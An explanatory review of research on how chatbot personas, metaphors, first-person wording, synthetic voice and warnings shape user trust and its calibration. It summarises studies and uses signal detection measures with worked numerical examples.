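# How persona, metaphor and presentation style in AI interfaces affect user trust and its calibration

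## What calibrated trust means and how it is measured

AI chatbots built on large language models answer questions in conversational prose. Each answer has a tone and a layout, and it often comes from a named character. The reader may also have already seen a description of what the system is. Researchers in human-computer interaction study how these features change what people believe and do. Much of this work concerns trust calibration, the match between how far people trust or follow a system and how accurate the system is.

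*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2026) includes two chatbot replies to community health workers in rural India, written to differ only in style. Both say that BCG, the vaccine against tuberculosis, is due at birth and that a child who missed it can still have it up to the age of one. The first comes from Info-Bot, which has a picture of a robot. The second comes from ASHA-Friend-Bot and attributes the schedule to Radhika, a fellow health worker in the area. (ASHA is the Indian government's title for these workers.) If health workers trust the second chatbot more, that may help or harm them, depending on what they do when the schedule is wrong.

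### Content, presentation and trust

The evidential content of an answer is its claims and the sources, data or reasons that support them. Presentation is everything that could change without changing this content. It includes the persona, which is the character a system presents through its name, role, personality, voice or way of referring to itself. Radhika's friend is a persona, and the robot is a minimal one. A metaphor describes the system by likening it to something familiar, such as a tool, a toddler or a companion, and users often see it before they type anything. Framing is the context, emphasis, analogy or appeal used to present a claim.

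Content and presentation are sometimes hard to separate. Another of the vaccination replies states that 84% of health workers in the block give BCG at birth. Wadhwa and her co-authors treat this as framing, but a reader could reasonably take the figure as evidence. Expressions of confidence are also hard to classify. A chatbot's "I am sure" is useful information if it appears mostly on right answers, but only a matter of style if it appears on every answer.

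Most of the vocabulary of trust predates chatbots. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machines, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of using the system or following its advice. In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and that intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust a machine and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance without changing trust.

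People can trust automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. With a chatbot, overreliance means following a wrong answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one.

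Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and the system's capability, and they add two properties that are important for chatbots. Resolution is how finely trust varies with capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment, as when someone trusts a chatbot to tidy a paragraph but not to cite a court case. A person can have the right level of trust on average and still follow all the wrong answers along with the right ones.

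Some measures capture only the average level of trust. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a prototype chatbot that subtracts an estimate of the system's trustworthiness from an estimate of the user's trust. A difference above a set threshold counts as over-trust, and one below the negative of that threshold counts as under-trust. The sign of the difference shows which way to correct. But both numbers are estimates, and they found that their trustworthiness score started from a general benchmark rather than evidence about the specific task. A single overall difference also can't show whether a user tells good answers from bad ones.

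### Warmth, competence and social responses to machines

The psychology of how people judge each other offers one explanation for why a name or a friendly tone would affect trust. *A model of (often mixed) stereotype content* (2002), by the psychologist Susan Fiske and three co-authors, sets out the stereotype content model, in which people judge social groups mainly on warmth (perceived friendliness) and competence (perceived ability). Many groups score high on one and low on the other. Each of the four combinations goes with a distinct emotion: admiration for groups seen as warm and competent, pity for the warm but incompetent, envy for the competent but cold, and contempt for those seen as neither.

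Researchers now also apply the two dimensions, warmth and competence, to AI systems. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes this as a prominent application of the theory that people treat computers much as they treat other people. The dimensions correspond fairly well to the grounds for trust that Lee and See list. Competence resembles performance, which is how well the system does its job, and warmth is closer to purpose, the perception that the system exists to serve the user's interests. When a user asks about a vaccination schedule, only competence has much to do with whether the answer is right, so a design that raises perceived warmth can raise trust without giving the user any better reason for it.

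The extension from people to machines is based on experiments that Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves began at Stanford University in the 1990s, under the name "Computers Are Social Actors". In one of them, participants rated a computer's performance more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when a second computer or a paper form did. People are polite in the same way when someone asks for an opinion of themselves, but the participants denied being polite to a machine. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviewed this work and argued that people apply social rules to computers "mindlessly", without deciding to.

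In an early study in the series, *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?* (Nass, Moon and colleagues, 1995), 48 people solved a problem with a computer that presented the same information in one of two styles. It either made confident assertions and went first, or made tentative suggestions and went second. Neither style was rated more competent overall, but dominant participants rated the dominant computer as more competent, and submissive participants the submissive one. A few cues in pre-written text were enough to produce this effect. The study measured only questionnaire ratings, so it doesn't show whether participants became better or worse at judging the computer's information.

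It is uncertain how far these results still hold. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, directly repeated the original study and found that participants no longer treated a desktop computer as if it were human. Heyselaar suggests that the effect may be specific to new technology. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer show it, while older adults do, particularly those aged 43 to 51. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* still predicts social responses to chatbots, because chatbots are recent and have richer social cues than desktop computers. This is reasonable, but it also implies that the responses may weaken as chatbots become ordinary. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) also points out that the early experiments mostly involved single sessions with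 fixed-rule machines, whereas current chatbots personalise their replies and keep track of earlier ones. The social-response account is best used to generate hypotheses about particular personas or tones, and each hypothesis needs its own test.

### Following right and wrong answers

The simplest test shows people some right answers and some wrong ones and records which they follow. Let H stand for the share of right answers they follow, and F for the share of wrong answers they follow. F is the rate of overreliance, and 1 − H is the rate of underreliance. The difference between the two shares is discernment:

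Discernment = H − F

Wadhwa and colleagues use a measure they call "calibrated trust" for the health workers. A worker scores 1 by following all the right answers and none of the wrong ones, and 0 by following every answer or rejecting every answer.

Discernment has a weakness. It can change because people have become worse at telling answers apart, or merely because they have become more willing to agree. Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, separates these two causes. It assumes that each answer leaves the reader with an impression of how right it seems. Right answers leave a stronger impression on average, but impressions vary, so the two bell curves overlap. The reader sets a threshold somewhere along the scale and follows every answer that lands above it. Two quantities describe the result:

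d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two bell curves, and a d′ of zero means that the reader cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. The threshold, c, is zero when it lies midway between the centres, negative when the reader tends to agree, and positive when the reader is reluctant to agree.

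*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to more than 41,000 human decisions in ten datasets, on tasks ranging from skin-cancer diagnosis to the detection of fake hotel reviews. When people's own judgement differed from the AI's, they adopted its advice 34% of the time if it was correct and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. These averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63. People were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to change their minds, and this reluctance lowered their accuracy because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

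Berger and his co-authors counted only disagreements because a person and an AI can reach the same answer independently, so agreement that looks like reliance may be coincidence. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on the subject, 20 of which asked participants to decide alone first, then showed them the AI's advice and let them revise their answer. This procedure yields two measures that avoid the problem. Relative AI reliance is how often people who started out wrong switch to correct advice, and relative self-reliance is how often people who started out right keep their answer despite wrong advice. In a task with two options, these measures match the 34% and 80% above.

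People who ask a chatbot a question often have no first answer to record, so chatbot studies cannot always use this method. Prior knowledge can then inflate discernment. A health worker who already knows the BCG schedule will accept the right version and reject a wrong one whatever she thinks of the chatbot. So the difference in discernment between groups randomly assigned to different presentations of the same answers is more informative than the level of discernment in a single experiment.

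### A worked example

In an invented example, users follow a plain assistant on 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. When a designer makes the assistant's manner warmer without changing the content, users follow 95% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones. The result is better on one measure, because users follow more right answers, and worse on another, because they also follow more wrong ones.

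| | Plain assistant | Warm assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed (H) | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong answers followed (F) | 60% | 75% |
| Discernment (H − F) | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Threshold (c) | −0.77 | −1.16 |
| Good decisions in 100, if the assistant is right 80% of the time | 80 | 81 |
| Good decisions in 100, if the assistant is right 50% of the time | 65 | 60 |

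Discernment fell by a third, almost entirely because users became more willing to agree. Their sensitivity barely changed, and if it had not changed at all, the lower threshold for agreeing would still have reduced discernment to about 0.21. The share of right answers that users followed was already close to its maximum, so agreeing more readily mainly increased the share of wrong answers they followed.

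The two problems have different remedies. A warning or a cooler tone might correct a threshold that is too low, whereas poor sensitivity calls for better evidence about each answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly separates the loss from relying on an AI too much or too little from the loss caused by people failing to distinguish one case from another. It measures both against the payoff a rational decision-maker would get in the same task.

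The last two rows of the table count a decision as good when the user follows a right answer or rejects a wrong one. If the assistant is right 80% of the time, then out of 100 answers, users of the plain version follow 72 right ones and reject 8 wrong ones, making 80 good decisions. Users of the warm version follow 76 and reject 5, making 81. At 50% accuracy the plain version does better, with 65 good decisions against 60. The two versions tie at 75% accuracy, where right answers are three times as common as wrong ones, because users of the warm version follow 5 percentage points more of the right answers but reject 15 points fewer of the wrong ones. Someone who followed every answer from the 80% assistant would make 80 good decisions, the same as users of the plain version, even though those users have higher discernment.

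Stakes shift the balance further. If following a wrong answer does five times the harm of rejecting a right one, the warm assistant comes out ahead only when it is right about 94% of the time or more. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best threshold in the related task of spotting errors. For the task of following answers it becomes:

β* = [P(wrong) ÷ P(right)] × [stake on a wrong answer ÷ stake on a right answer]

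The stake is the difference in value between handling an answer of that kind well and handling it badly. The result, β*, is a likelihood ratio. The reader should act on an answer only if the impression it gives is at least β* times as common among right answers as among wrong ones. With equal stakes, β* is 0.25 for an assistant that is right 80% of the time and 1 for one that is right half the time, so no single level of agreement is right for every assistant. The thresholds in the example are about 0.45 for the plain assistant and 0.32 for the warm one. Both are too strict for the better assistant and too lenient for the worse one. On this account, overreliance means a threshold that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion means one that is too strict.

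Sensitivity is also hard to estimate from small samples. A participant who follows five right answers out of five has an H of 1, for which z is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends a common correction, which adds one half to the count and one to the total, so that five out of five becomes 5.5 out of 6. Even large experiments leave considerable error. With a thousand independent judgements of right answers and a thousand of wrong ones for each assistant, the difference in d′ in the example would have a standard error of about 0.10, which is more than the difference itself. The same data would clearly show the fall in discernment, which would be over four standard errors. A study may therefore need much less data to establish that a warm manner lowers discernment than to establish why.

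### Stated confidence

Some studies ask readers how likely an answer is to be right, on a scale from 0 to 100%, instead of whether they would follow it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, use two measures for such data. The first is expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and then averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

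ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

The second is the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUC measures how well confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, as d′ does for decisions. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, the plain assistant's d′ of 1.03 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.77.

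The two measures can give opposite results. If an assistant is right 70% of the time, a reader who assigns 70% confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero but an AUC of 0.5, and cannot tell which answers to reject. Another reader, who assigns 95% to every right answer and 85% to every wrong one, is badly overconfident about the wrong answers and has an ECE of 0.29, but a perfect AUC of 1. This reader could avoid every mistake by following only the answers they rated above 90%.

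The probability a language model assigns to its own answer is a kind of confidence and can be scored with the same formulas. The calibration gap is how much worse calibrated readers' confidence is than the model's. The discrimination gap is how much worse readers are than the model at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers normally see only the model's prose, not its probability, and Steyvers and colleagues found both gaps when people read the models' ordinary explanations.

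### Ratings, stated decisions and behaviour

Studies of trust collect three kinds of evidence: attitudes, stated decisions and observed behaviour. Researchers usually measure attitudes with questionnaire ratings of how trustworthy, warm or competent a system seems. Stated decisions are participants' reports of what they would do. Wadhwa and colleagues collected stated decisions when they asked health workers a yes-or-no question about mock-up conversations, although they call the measure behavioural. Observed behaviour is what people do, such as submitting an answer, changing it after advice, or checking a source. It is the strongest evidence of reliance, but most of it comes from experiments whose participants have little at stake. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or paid online workers, and about a third of the studies simulated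 the AI.

Trust ratings are poor substitutes for the other two measures. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. This single result surprised the field, but it shows that people who trust automation don't necessarily use it carelessly. Raees and Papangelis likewise conclude that high ratings of trust or confidence do not show whether people rely on an AI appropriately.

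Behavioural measures can show whether trust is calibrated only if the study also considers whether the AI's answers were right. Eight of the 22 studies reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. Neither figure alone separates good decisions from bad ones. In the worked example, a warmer manner raises overall agreement with the 80% assistant from 84% to 91%, and with the 50% assistant from 75% to 85%. The first change slightly helps users and the second harms them, but a trust questionnaire would probably show an increase in both cases.

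A study can measure calibration only if some of the AI's answers are right and some are wrong. Otherwise, more trust will always look good (if every answer is right) or always look bad (if every answer is wrong). Experimenters often make half the answers wrong, as Wadhwa and colleagues did, which gives equal weight to both kinds of error. But the total number of good decisions then applies only to an assistant that is wrong half the time. Reporting H and F separately is more useful because readers can then estimate the effect for an assistant of any accuracy, assuming people would keep the same threshold if they saw fewer mistakes.

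## Metaphors and descriptions given before use

People usually know something about a chatbot before they read its first answer, perhaps from an advertisement, a news story or the start screen. Microsoft built two chatbots, Xiaoice and Tay, on the same underlying technology but marketed Xiaoice as an "empathetic ear" and Tay as an "AI that's got no chill". Xiaoice gained millions of monthly users, whereas Microsoft withdrew Tay within 16 hours because it attracted trolls. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) use this pair to ask whether a description can change how people judge a system, but they caution that many other things could explain what happened to the two chatbots.

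A description given before use is the same for every answer, so it cannot indicate whether a particular answer is right. In signal detection terms, it should most directly affect the user's threshold for agreeing. It could improve sensitivity only indirectly, by changing what the user looks for. For example, someone told that a chatbot works by predicting words might check its answers more closely for contradictions.

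### Assimilation and contrast

Psychologists have two rival theories of how expectations affect judgement. According to assimilation theory, people adjust what they perceive to fit what they expected, so a flattering description improves their opinion of a system. In one experiment that Khadpe and his co-authors cite, people rated an interactive system higher if they had first read a positive review of it. According to contrast theory, people judge an experience by how much it differs from their expectations, so a flattering description worsens their opinion if the system falls short of it. In interviews, users of voice assistants said that hidden jokes had made the assistant seem cleverer than it was, and that its limits then disappointed them.

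A simple formula covers both theories:

Rating = performance + k × (expectation − performance)

Under assimilation, people's ratings move toward what they expected, and under contrast they move away from it. Suppose two people see the same performance, worth 4 on a five-point scale, but one expected a 5 and the other a 2. If their ratings move toward their expectations by 30% of the gap between expectation and performance (k = 0.3), they give 4.3 and 3.4. If their ratings move away by the same amount (k = −0.3), they give 3.7 and 4.6. Some assimilation is reasonable when the description is accurate and the user has seen little of the system.

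### Warm and competent metaphors

Khadpe and his co-authors tested these predictions with metaphors that varied in warmth and competence. They asked online workers to rate candidate metaphors from 1 to 5 on each dimension, then chose one for each combination of high and low. The "trained professional travel assistant" was warm and competent, the "shrewd travel executive" competent but cold, the "toddler" warm but not competent, and the "inexperienced teenager" neither. The professional scored 4.05 for competence and the toddler 1.54.

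In the first study, participants read that they were about to chat with a bot modelled on one of these figures, or read no metaphor. They then planned a holiday from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris by text chat. One of five customer-support workers secretly played the bot, a method known as Wizard of Oz. The workers gave emotionally neutral replies from a fixed database of hotels and flights, and told participants when it had no answer. They did not know which metaphor the participant had read, so any difference in the ratings should come from the description. The researchers excluded 13 people who suspected they were chatting with a human, which left 140.

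The table compares the two low-competence metaphors with the two high-competence ones on scales from 1 to 5. The last row comes from the third study, in which 80 other people read a description but never used the bot.

| | Low-competence metaphor | High-competence metaphor |
|---|---|---|
| Usability expected before use | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability rated after use | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to adopt the bot | 4.25 | 3.42 |
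| Desire to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |
| Interest in trying it, without use | 1.50 | 2.95 |

The competent metaphors raised expected usability by 0.69 points and lowered the later rating by 0.44. The formula above then gives a k of about −0.64, a clear contrast effect. Both groups rated the bot as more usable than they had expected, so those who had read a competent metaphor were less pleasantly surprised rather than disappointed.

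Warmth had the opposite effect. Participants wanted to cooperate more with a bot that had a warm metaphor (4.23 against 3.85), wrote more words to it (101 against 82) and spent about four minutes longer with it. Khadpe and colleagues interpret this as partial support for assimilation. The support is fairly weak, because warm metaphors had no significant effect on ratings of the bot's warmth after use (3.64 against 3.50), on usability ratings or on the intention to adopt the bot.

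The second study recruited 120 people, bringing the total who used the bot to 260. It compared five warm metaphors, listed here from least to most competent: the toddler, a middle schooler, a young student, a recent graduate and the trained professional. Intention to adopt the bot fell steadily as the metaphor became more competent, from 4.42 for the toddler to 3.35 for the professional. But only the toddler differed significantly from any of the others, and each group had only about 20 people. The benefit may therefore depend on setting expectations so low that almost any competent travel agent would exceed them.

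In the third study, people who had only read the description were much keener to try a chatbot described as a professional (3.35) than one described as a toddler (1.63), which explains why companies rarely use the toddler description. The metaphors that attract users are therefore also the ones that lead to worse ratings later. Khadpe and his co-authors suggest a compromise, such as introducing the bot as a "professional trainee" that improves over time, or having it mention early on that it is still learning. They also had people rate the public descriptions of five real chatbots, including Xiaoice and Tay, and found that the competence these projected fell between that of the recent graduate and the trained professional.

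None of this measures trust calibration. The participants rated their experience and stated their intentions. The researchers didn't ask how trustworthy the bot was or vary how well it performed. The contrast effect also depends on users noticing how well the bot performs. A traveller can tell that a bot has failed to find a hotel, but can't easily tell that it has given the wrong departure time. If errors are hard to spot, users may never discover that a description was inflated, and a modest description may leave them so pleasantly surprised that they stop checking.

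### Human and non-human metaphors

Two later experiments compared human and non-human metaphors and found very little effect on trust. In the first, *Great Chain of Agents* (Jung, Qiu and colleagues, 2022), a text chatbot guided 341 crowd workers (people paid to do small online tasks) as they either classified birds' beaks or looked up birds on Wikipedia. The chatbot appeared as God, a trained professional, a dog, an avocado or a book, or had no metaphor.

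Neither trust nor the accuracy of the workers' output differed significantly between these versions. Workers enjoyed the task less with the book metaphor than with the dog, the professional or no metaphor, but they found it less mentally demanding with the book than with God, the professional or the avocado. They reported a heavier workload and lower usability with the God metaphor than with no metaphor.

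The study's design makes the lack of a difference in trust less surprising. Jung and colleagues chose the avocado and the book because earlier raters had found them relatively warm and competent, and chose the professional and the dog on similar grounds from previous research. This removed much of the variation in warmth and competence that had mattered in the travel study. The chatbot also only handed out tasks, so the workers had no advice to accept or reject, and accuracy reflected their own work.

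The second experiment, *Examining Humanness as a Metaphor to Design Voice User Interfaces* (Desai, Dubiel and Leiva, 2024), played recorded conversations with voice assistants to 240 people who regularly use them. The assistant resembled a doctor or a health encyclopedia for health questions, and a financial advisor or a calculator for finance questions. Listeners found the doctor slightly more likeable than the encyclopedia (4.32 against 4.22 out of 5) and slightly more enjoyable (5.43 against 5.32 out of 7). In finance they had no clear preference. Trust did not differ significantly within either domain. With both domains combined, trust averaged 5.62 out of 7 for the human metaphors and 5.58 for the non-human ones, a statistically significant difference but too small to matter much in practice.

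The recordings differed in more than the metaphor. Both health versions recommended at least 150 minutes of moderate exercise a week, but the encyclopedia version attributed the figure to the American Heart Association, while the doctor version gave no source. The human versions were also chattier, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the metaphor from the effects of the evidence and persona in the answers.

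Desai and colleagues also tested the description more cleanly, by telling half the listeners which metaphor they were about to hear and telling the other half nothing. Only one of 15 tests showed that this significantly changed the comparison between human and non-human versions. In that test, listeners were somewhat more willing to adopt the non-human versions if they did not know the metaphor. One significant result in 15 is about what chance would produce, so there is little evidence that the label mattered once people had heard the conversation.

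### Companion, tool or machine

Public discussion of language models relies on a few broad descriptions. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) made a video of under five minutes for each of three common ones: machine, tool and companion. The machine video explained how a model predicts the next word. The tool video listed uses and gave tips for writing good requests, and the companion video compared talking to a model with talking to a close friend. All three shared a narrator, a similar introduction and conclusion, and a passage on how models learn from data.

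In November 2024, 470 American adults with little knowledge of AI watched one of the videos or none. They then rated, from 1 to 7, to what extent language models have each of 40 mental capacities. Those who watched the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups for cognitive capacities such as remembering and reasoning (5.00 against 4.47) and for emotional capacities (2.15 against 1.62), although even they mostly denied that models have emotions. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the companion video mentioned.

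Viewers of the tool video trusted the outputs of language models most, at 4.77 out of 7, and viewers of the companion video least, at 4.31, so seeing more of a mind in the system did not mean trusting it more. Part of this difference may come from the tool video's content, which described many things that models do well. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) found a similar pattern with written articles about AI. Among 862 readers, presenting AI as progress raised trust in it, and machine-like wording raised trust further. In a second experiment, with 868 people using an interactive format, the framing raised trust only indirectly, by reducing fear. Silva Luna and colleagues describe the effects as modest.

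People also form their own view of what AI is, whatever description they read. *Tool or Social Actor?* (Klein and Utz, 2026) surveyed active users of conversational AI in four waves, with 618 people in the first and 485 in the fourth. Within each wave, whether people saw AI as a tool or a social actor was related to how credible they found it. This relationship was mediated by how much they enjoyed using it and how intelligent they thought it was.

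Klein and Utz tested whether a change in one person's view led to a later change in that person's credibility ratings, using a statistical model that separates stable differences between people from changes within each person. The results did not support the same chain of effects over time. The link within each wave may therefore reflect lasting differences between users, such as general enthusiasm for technology, and is weak evidence that a new description would change anyone's judgement. The survey also did not compare credibility ratings with whether the AI's answers were right.

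### Descriptions and wrong answers

A second experiment by Chen and colleagues varied both the description and the correctness of the chatbot's answers. In August 2025, 604 people watched one of the same videos or none, and then answered eight factual questions with the help of a fictitious chatbot called Theta. Each question had two possible answers. One asked whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. Theta was right on half the questions. Half of its right replies and half of its wrong ones contradicted themselves, for example by first giving 7 seconds and then about 30.

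The videos made no significant difference to overall reliance. Participants gave the same answer as Theta 76.6% of the time after the companion video, 75.1% after the machine video, 74.4% after the tool video and 75.8% after no video. People who attributed more cognitive capacities to language models relied on Theta more. But even if that relationship were causal, the half-point increase in these attributions from the companion video would raise agreement by only about 1.5 percentage points, too little for an experiment of this size to detect reliably.

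Participants were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. They agreed with about 80% of Theta's wrong answers and 71% of its right ones, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. The researchers chose questions outside common knowledge and suggest that many participants already held mistaken beliefs. Prior beliefs can therefore lower measured discernment as well as raise it.

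The machine video did have one effect on reliance. Its viewers followed 57% of the self-contradictory replies and 87% of the consistent ones, compared with 62% and 85% across all participants. A description could improve reliance indirectly in this way, by making people respond more to features of individual answers. In this experiment, responding to contradictions could not help viewers find the right answer, because contradictions were equally common in right and wrong replies. The researchers did not test whether any video changed how people responded to right answers compared with wrong ones, so each description's effect on discernment is unknown.

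In ordinary use, contradictions are probably more common in wrong answers. As an invented example, suppose they appear in 10% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and that people react only to the contradictions. At the rates above, discernment would be about 0.09 for viewers of the machine video and 0.07 for the average participant. That would be a real but small gain for a five-minute lesson.

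Using the system also weakened some effects of the videos. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who rated the model's cognitive capacities before working with Theta gave an average of 5.83, while those who rated them afterward gave 5.41. For the tool video, the averages were 5.33 before and 4.79 after. Theta was unusually unreliable, however, and a chatbot that made fewer visible mistakes might not change people's first impressions.

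### Warnings of political bias

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tests whether a description that accuses ChatGPT of political bias weakens its ability to correct misconceptions. The 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant discussed one such belief with ChatGPT over three rounds, and ChatGPT had instructions to argue for the economists' view without making up evidence.

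Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw a blank screen. Another quarter read a general caution that AI systems may be biased and are "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". The third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The last group read the same warning with details about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Republicans read about his $200,000 donation towards Joe Biden's re-election, and Democrats about his $1 million donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. Both donations were real, so the researchers could describe the same company in politically opposite ways without deceiving anyone.

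After a blank screen, agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the shorter warning and 0.86 after the longer one, which means the warnings reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%. The share of participants who completely reversed their view was 34.4% after the blank screen and 22.1% after the longer warning. The general caution had no detectable effect. These results suggest that people react to a specific accusation against the source but pass over a general disclaimer, such as a chatbot's standing notice that it can make mistakes.

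Republicans were already more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them, but the effect of the warnings did not differ significantly between the parties. In the transcripts, people who had read the longer warning wrote and argued more, treating ChatGPT as an opponent, but were not clearly more dismissive. Their general trust in AI chatbots fell by 0.10 standard deviations, about half the effect on their beliefs about the economic question (0.22), so a questionnaire on general trust would have understated the change.

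If the economists are right, this loss of persuasion is a form of underreliance, because the warnings made people less willing to accept correct information. The same resistance could be useful against a chatbot that spreads falsehoods. DiGiuseppe and Robison had ChatGPT argue only for the economists' position, so they measured the harm of a warning but not its possible benefit. Measuring the benefit would require another group of participants, for whom ChatGPT argued for the misconceptions.

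## Personas, first-person speech and voice

Users see a description such as "toddler" or "companion" once, before the conversation starts, whereas a persona is present in every answer. A persona combines cues that designers can vary separately, such as the chatbot's name, picture, professional role and personality, whether it calls itself "I", and whether it speaks aloud. Like a description, a persona that stays the same on right and wrong answers should mainly affect how readily users agree. But a persona can also change the evidence in the answers, because designers often create one by instructing a language model to write as a character. A model told to be cheerful, for example, may leave out bad news.

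### First-person wording and speech

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) tested grammatical person and speech together in an online experiment with 2,165 American adults. Each participant asked what looked like a language model 20 prepared questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone received the same answers, introduced to some participants with "Here's what I found" and to others with "Here's what the system found". Some participants only read the answers, while others also heard them in a synthetic female voice.

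Using "I" did not make the system seem more human-like or more trustworthy overall, and it did not change the average rating of the answers' accuracy. But with "I", participants rated the answers about medication as more accurate and less risky, and the answers about careers as less accurate and riskier. The question about risk asked how risky it would be if the information were wrong. A pronoun can't change that, so participants may have used the question to express their general confidence in the answer.

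The researchers speculate that readers take "I" as a sign of expertise when an answer is full of medical detail, but as a sign of mere opinion when it is about someone's career. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. The difference in wording was also very small, and it came in an opening phrase that participants saw 20 times and may have stopped reading. A chatbot that uses "I" throughout its answers could have a larger effect.

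Speech had a clearer effect. Participants who heard the voice found the system more human-like and its answers more accurate, though the voice raised accuracy ratings less for medication and careers than for other topics. It did not change the system's overall trustworthiness rating or, in general, whether participants said they would check the answers elsewhere. As with DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings of political bias, researchers who asked only about trust in general would have missed most of the change.

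Participants who saw the system as more human-like also rated it as more trustworthy. But adding speech in the experiment raised perceived human-likeness without raising overall trustworthiness, which is a reason to doubt that making a chatbot more human-like increases trust. The correlation may partly reflect people who give generous ratings on every question.

In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) varied the same two cues and compared 1,530 American adults from four generations. The youngest, aged 18 to 26, found the system less human-like than older participants did, trusted it less and rated its answers as less accurate. Baby boomers, aged 58 to 78, were more likely to verify information about medication and health disorders, while the youngest group was more likely to verify information about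 cooking.

Speech nonetheless increased perceived human-likeness and accuracy consistently across generations, and "I" again had no general effect. The consistent effect of speech complicates the earlier finding that young adults no longer treat computers socially. If they had stopped responding to human-like cues, the voice should have affected them less, but Cohn and colleagues found no such difference. Young adults seem to start with less trust but still respond to the voice.

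Both experiments relied on ratings and stated intentions, and neither compared reactions to right and wrong answers. Reading the same text aloud adds no evidence that it is true, so the higher accuracy ratings had no basis in the content. If the voice also makes wrong answers more believable, it will increase overreliance.

An assistant's pleasant voice may also affect how people judge risks unrelated to its answers. *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks*, an October 2026 article by KU News, describes a survey of 277 voice assistant users by Andrew Chen's team at the University of Kansas. Users who found their assistant more human-like enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk. Because this was a survey, it is also possible that worrying less about security leads people to enjoy their assistants more.

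### Names, pictures and human-like manner

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz et al., 2025) reports two studies of what makes a chatbot seem human and whether seeming human affects trust. In the first, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food, then explained what had made it seem human or not. They most often cited the flow of the conversation (32%), how well the chatbot understood their perspective (24%) and the speed of its replies (23%).

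Fewer than 0.5% of participants mentioned consciousness, morality or a soul, but 75% rated the chatbot as conscious to some degree when a questionnaire asked directly. The questions may have prompted a judgement they would not otherwise have made, which is a reason for caution about ratings of human-likeness in general.

The second study tested different chatbot designs with 2,400 people, 400 in each of six countries. One version had a human emoji as its picture, a locally familiar name such as Alex, an informal style, and replies that varied in length and speed. The other had a robot emoji, a neutral style, and consistently quick replies. Separately, the researchers made the chatbot either sociable, with empathy and follow-up questions, or factual and focused on the task.

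Participants rated the version with both sets of human-like features 0.39 points more human-like, on a five-point scale, than the version with neither. They also sent it more messages, but they did not trust it more. In a game with real incentives, they chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, and the average amounts differed by 0.002 standard deviations between the two versions. The study was large enough to rule out a difference of more than 0.2 standard deviations, so this is good evidence that any average effect was small.

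Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that the human-like features failed to raise trust because they did not change how competent or intelligent the chatbot seemed. That would fit the distinction between warmth and competence. But entrusting points to a chatbot is different from following its answers. A chat about food also gives people little reason to rely on the chatbot, so the result may not carry over to medical or financial questions.

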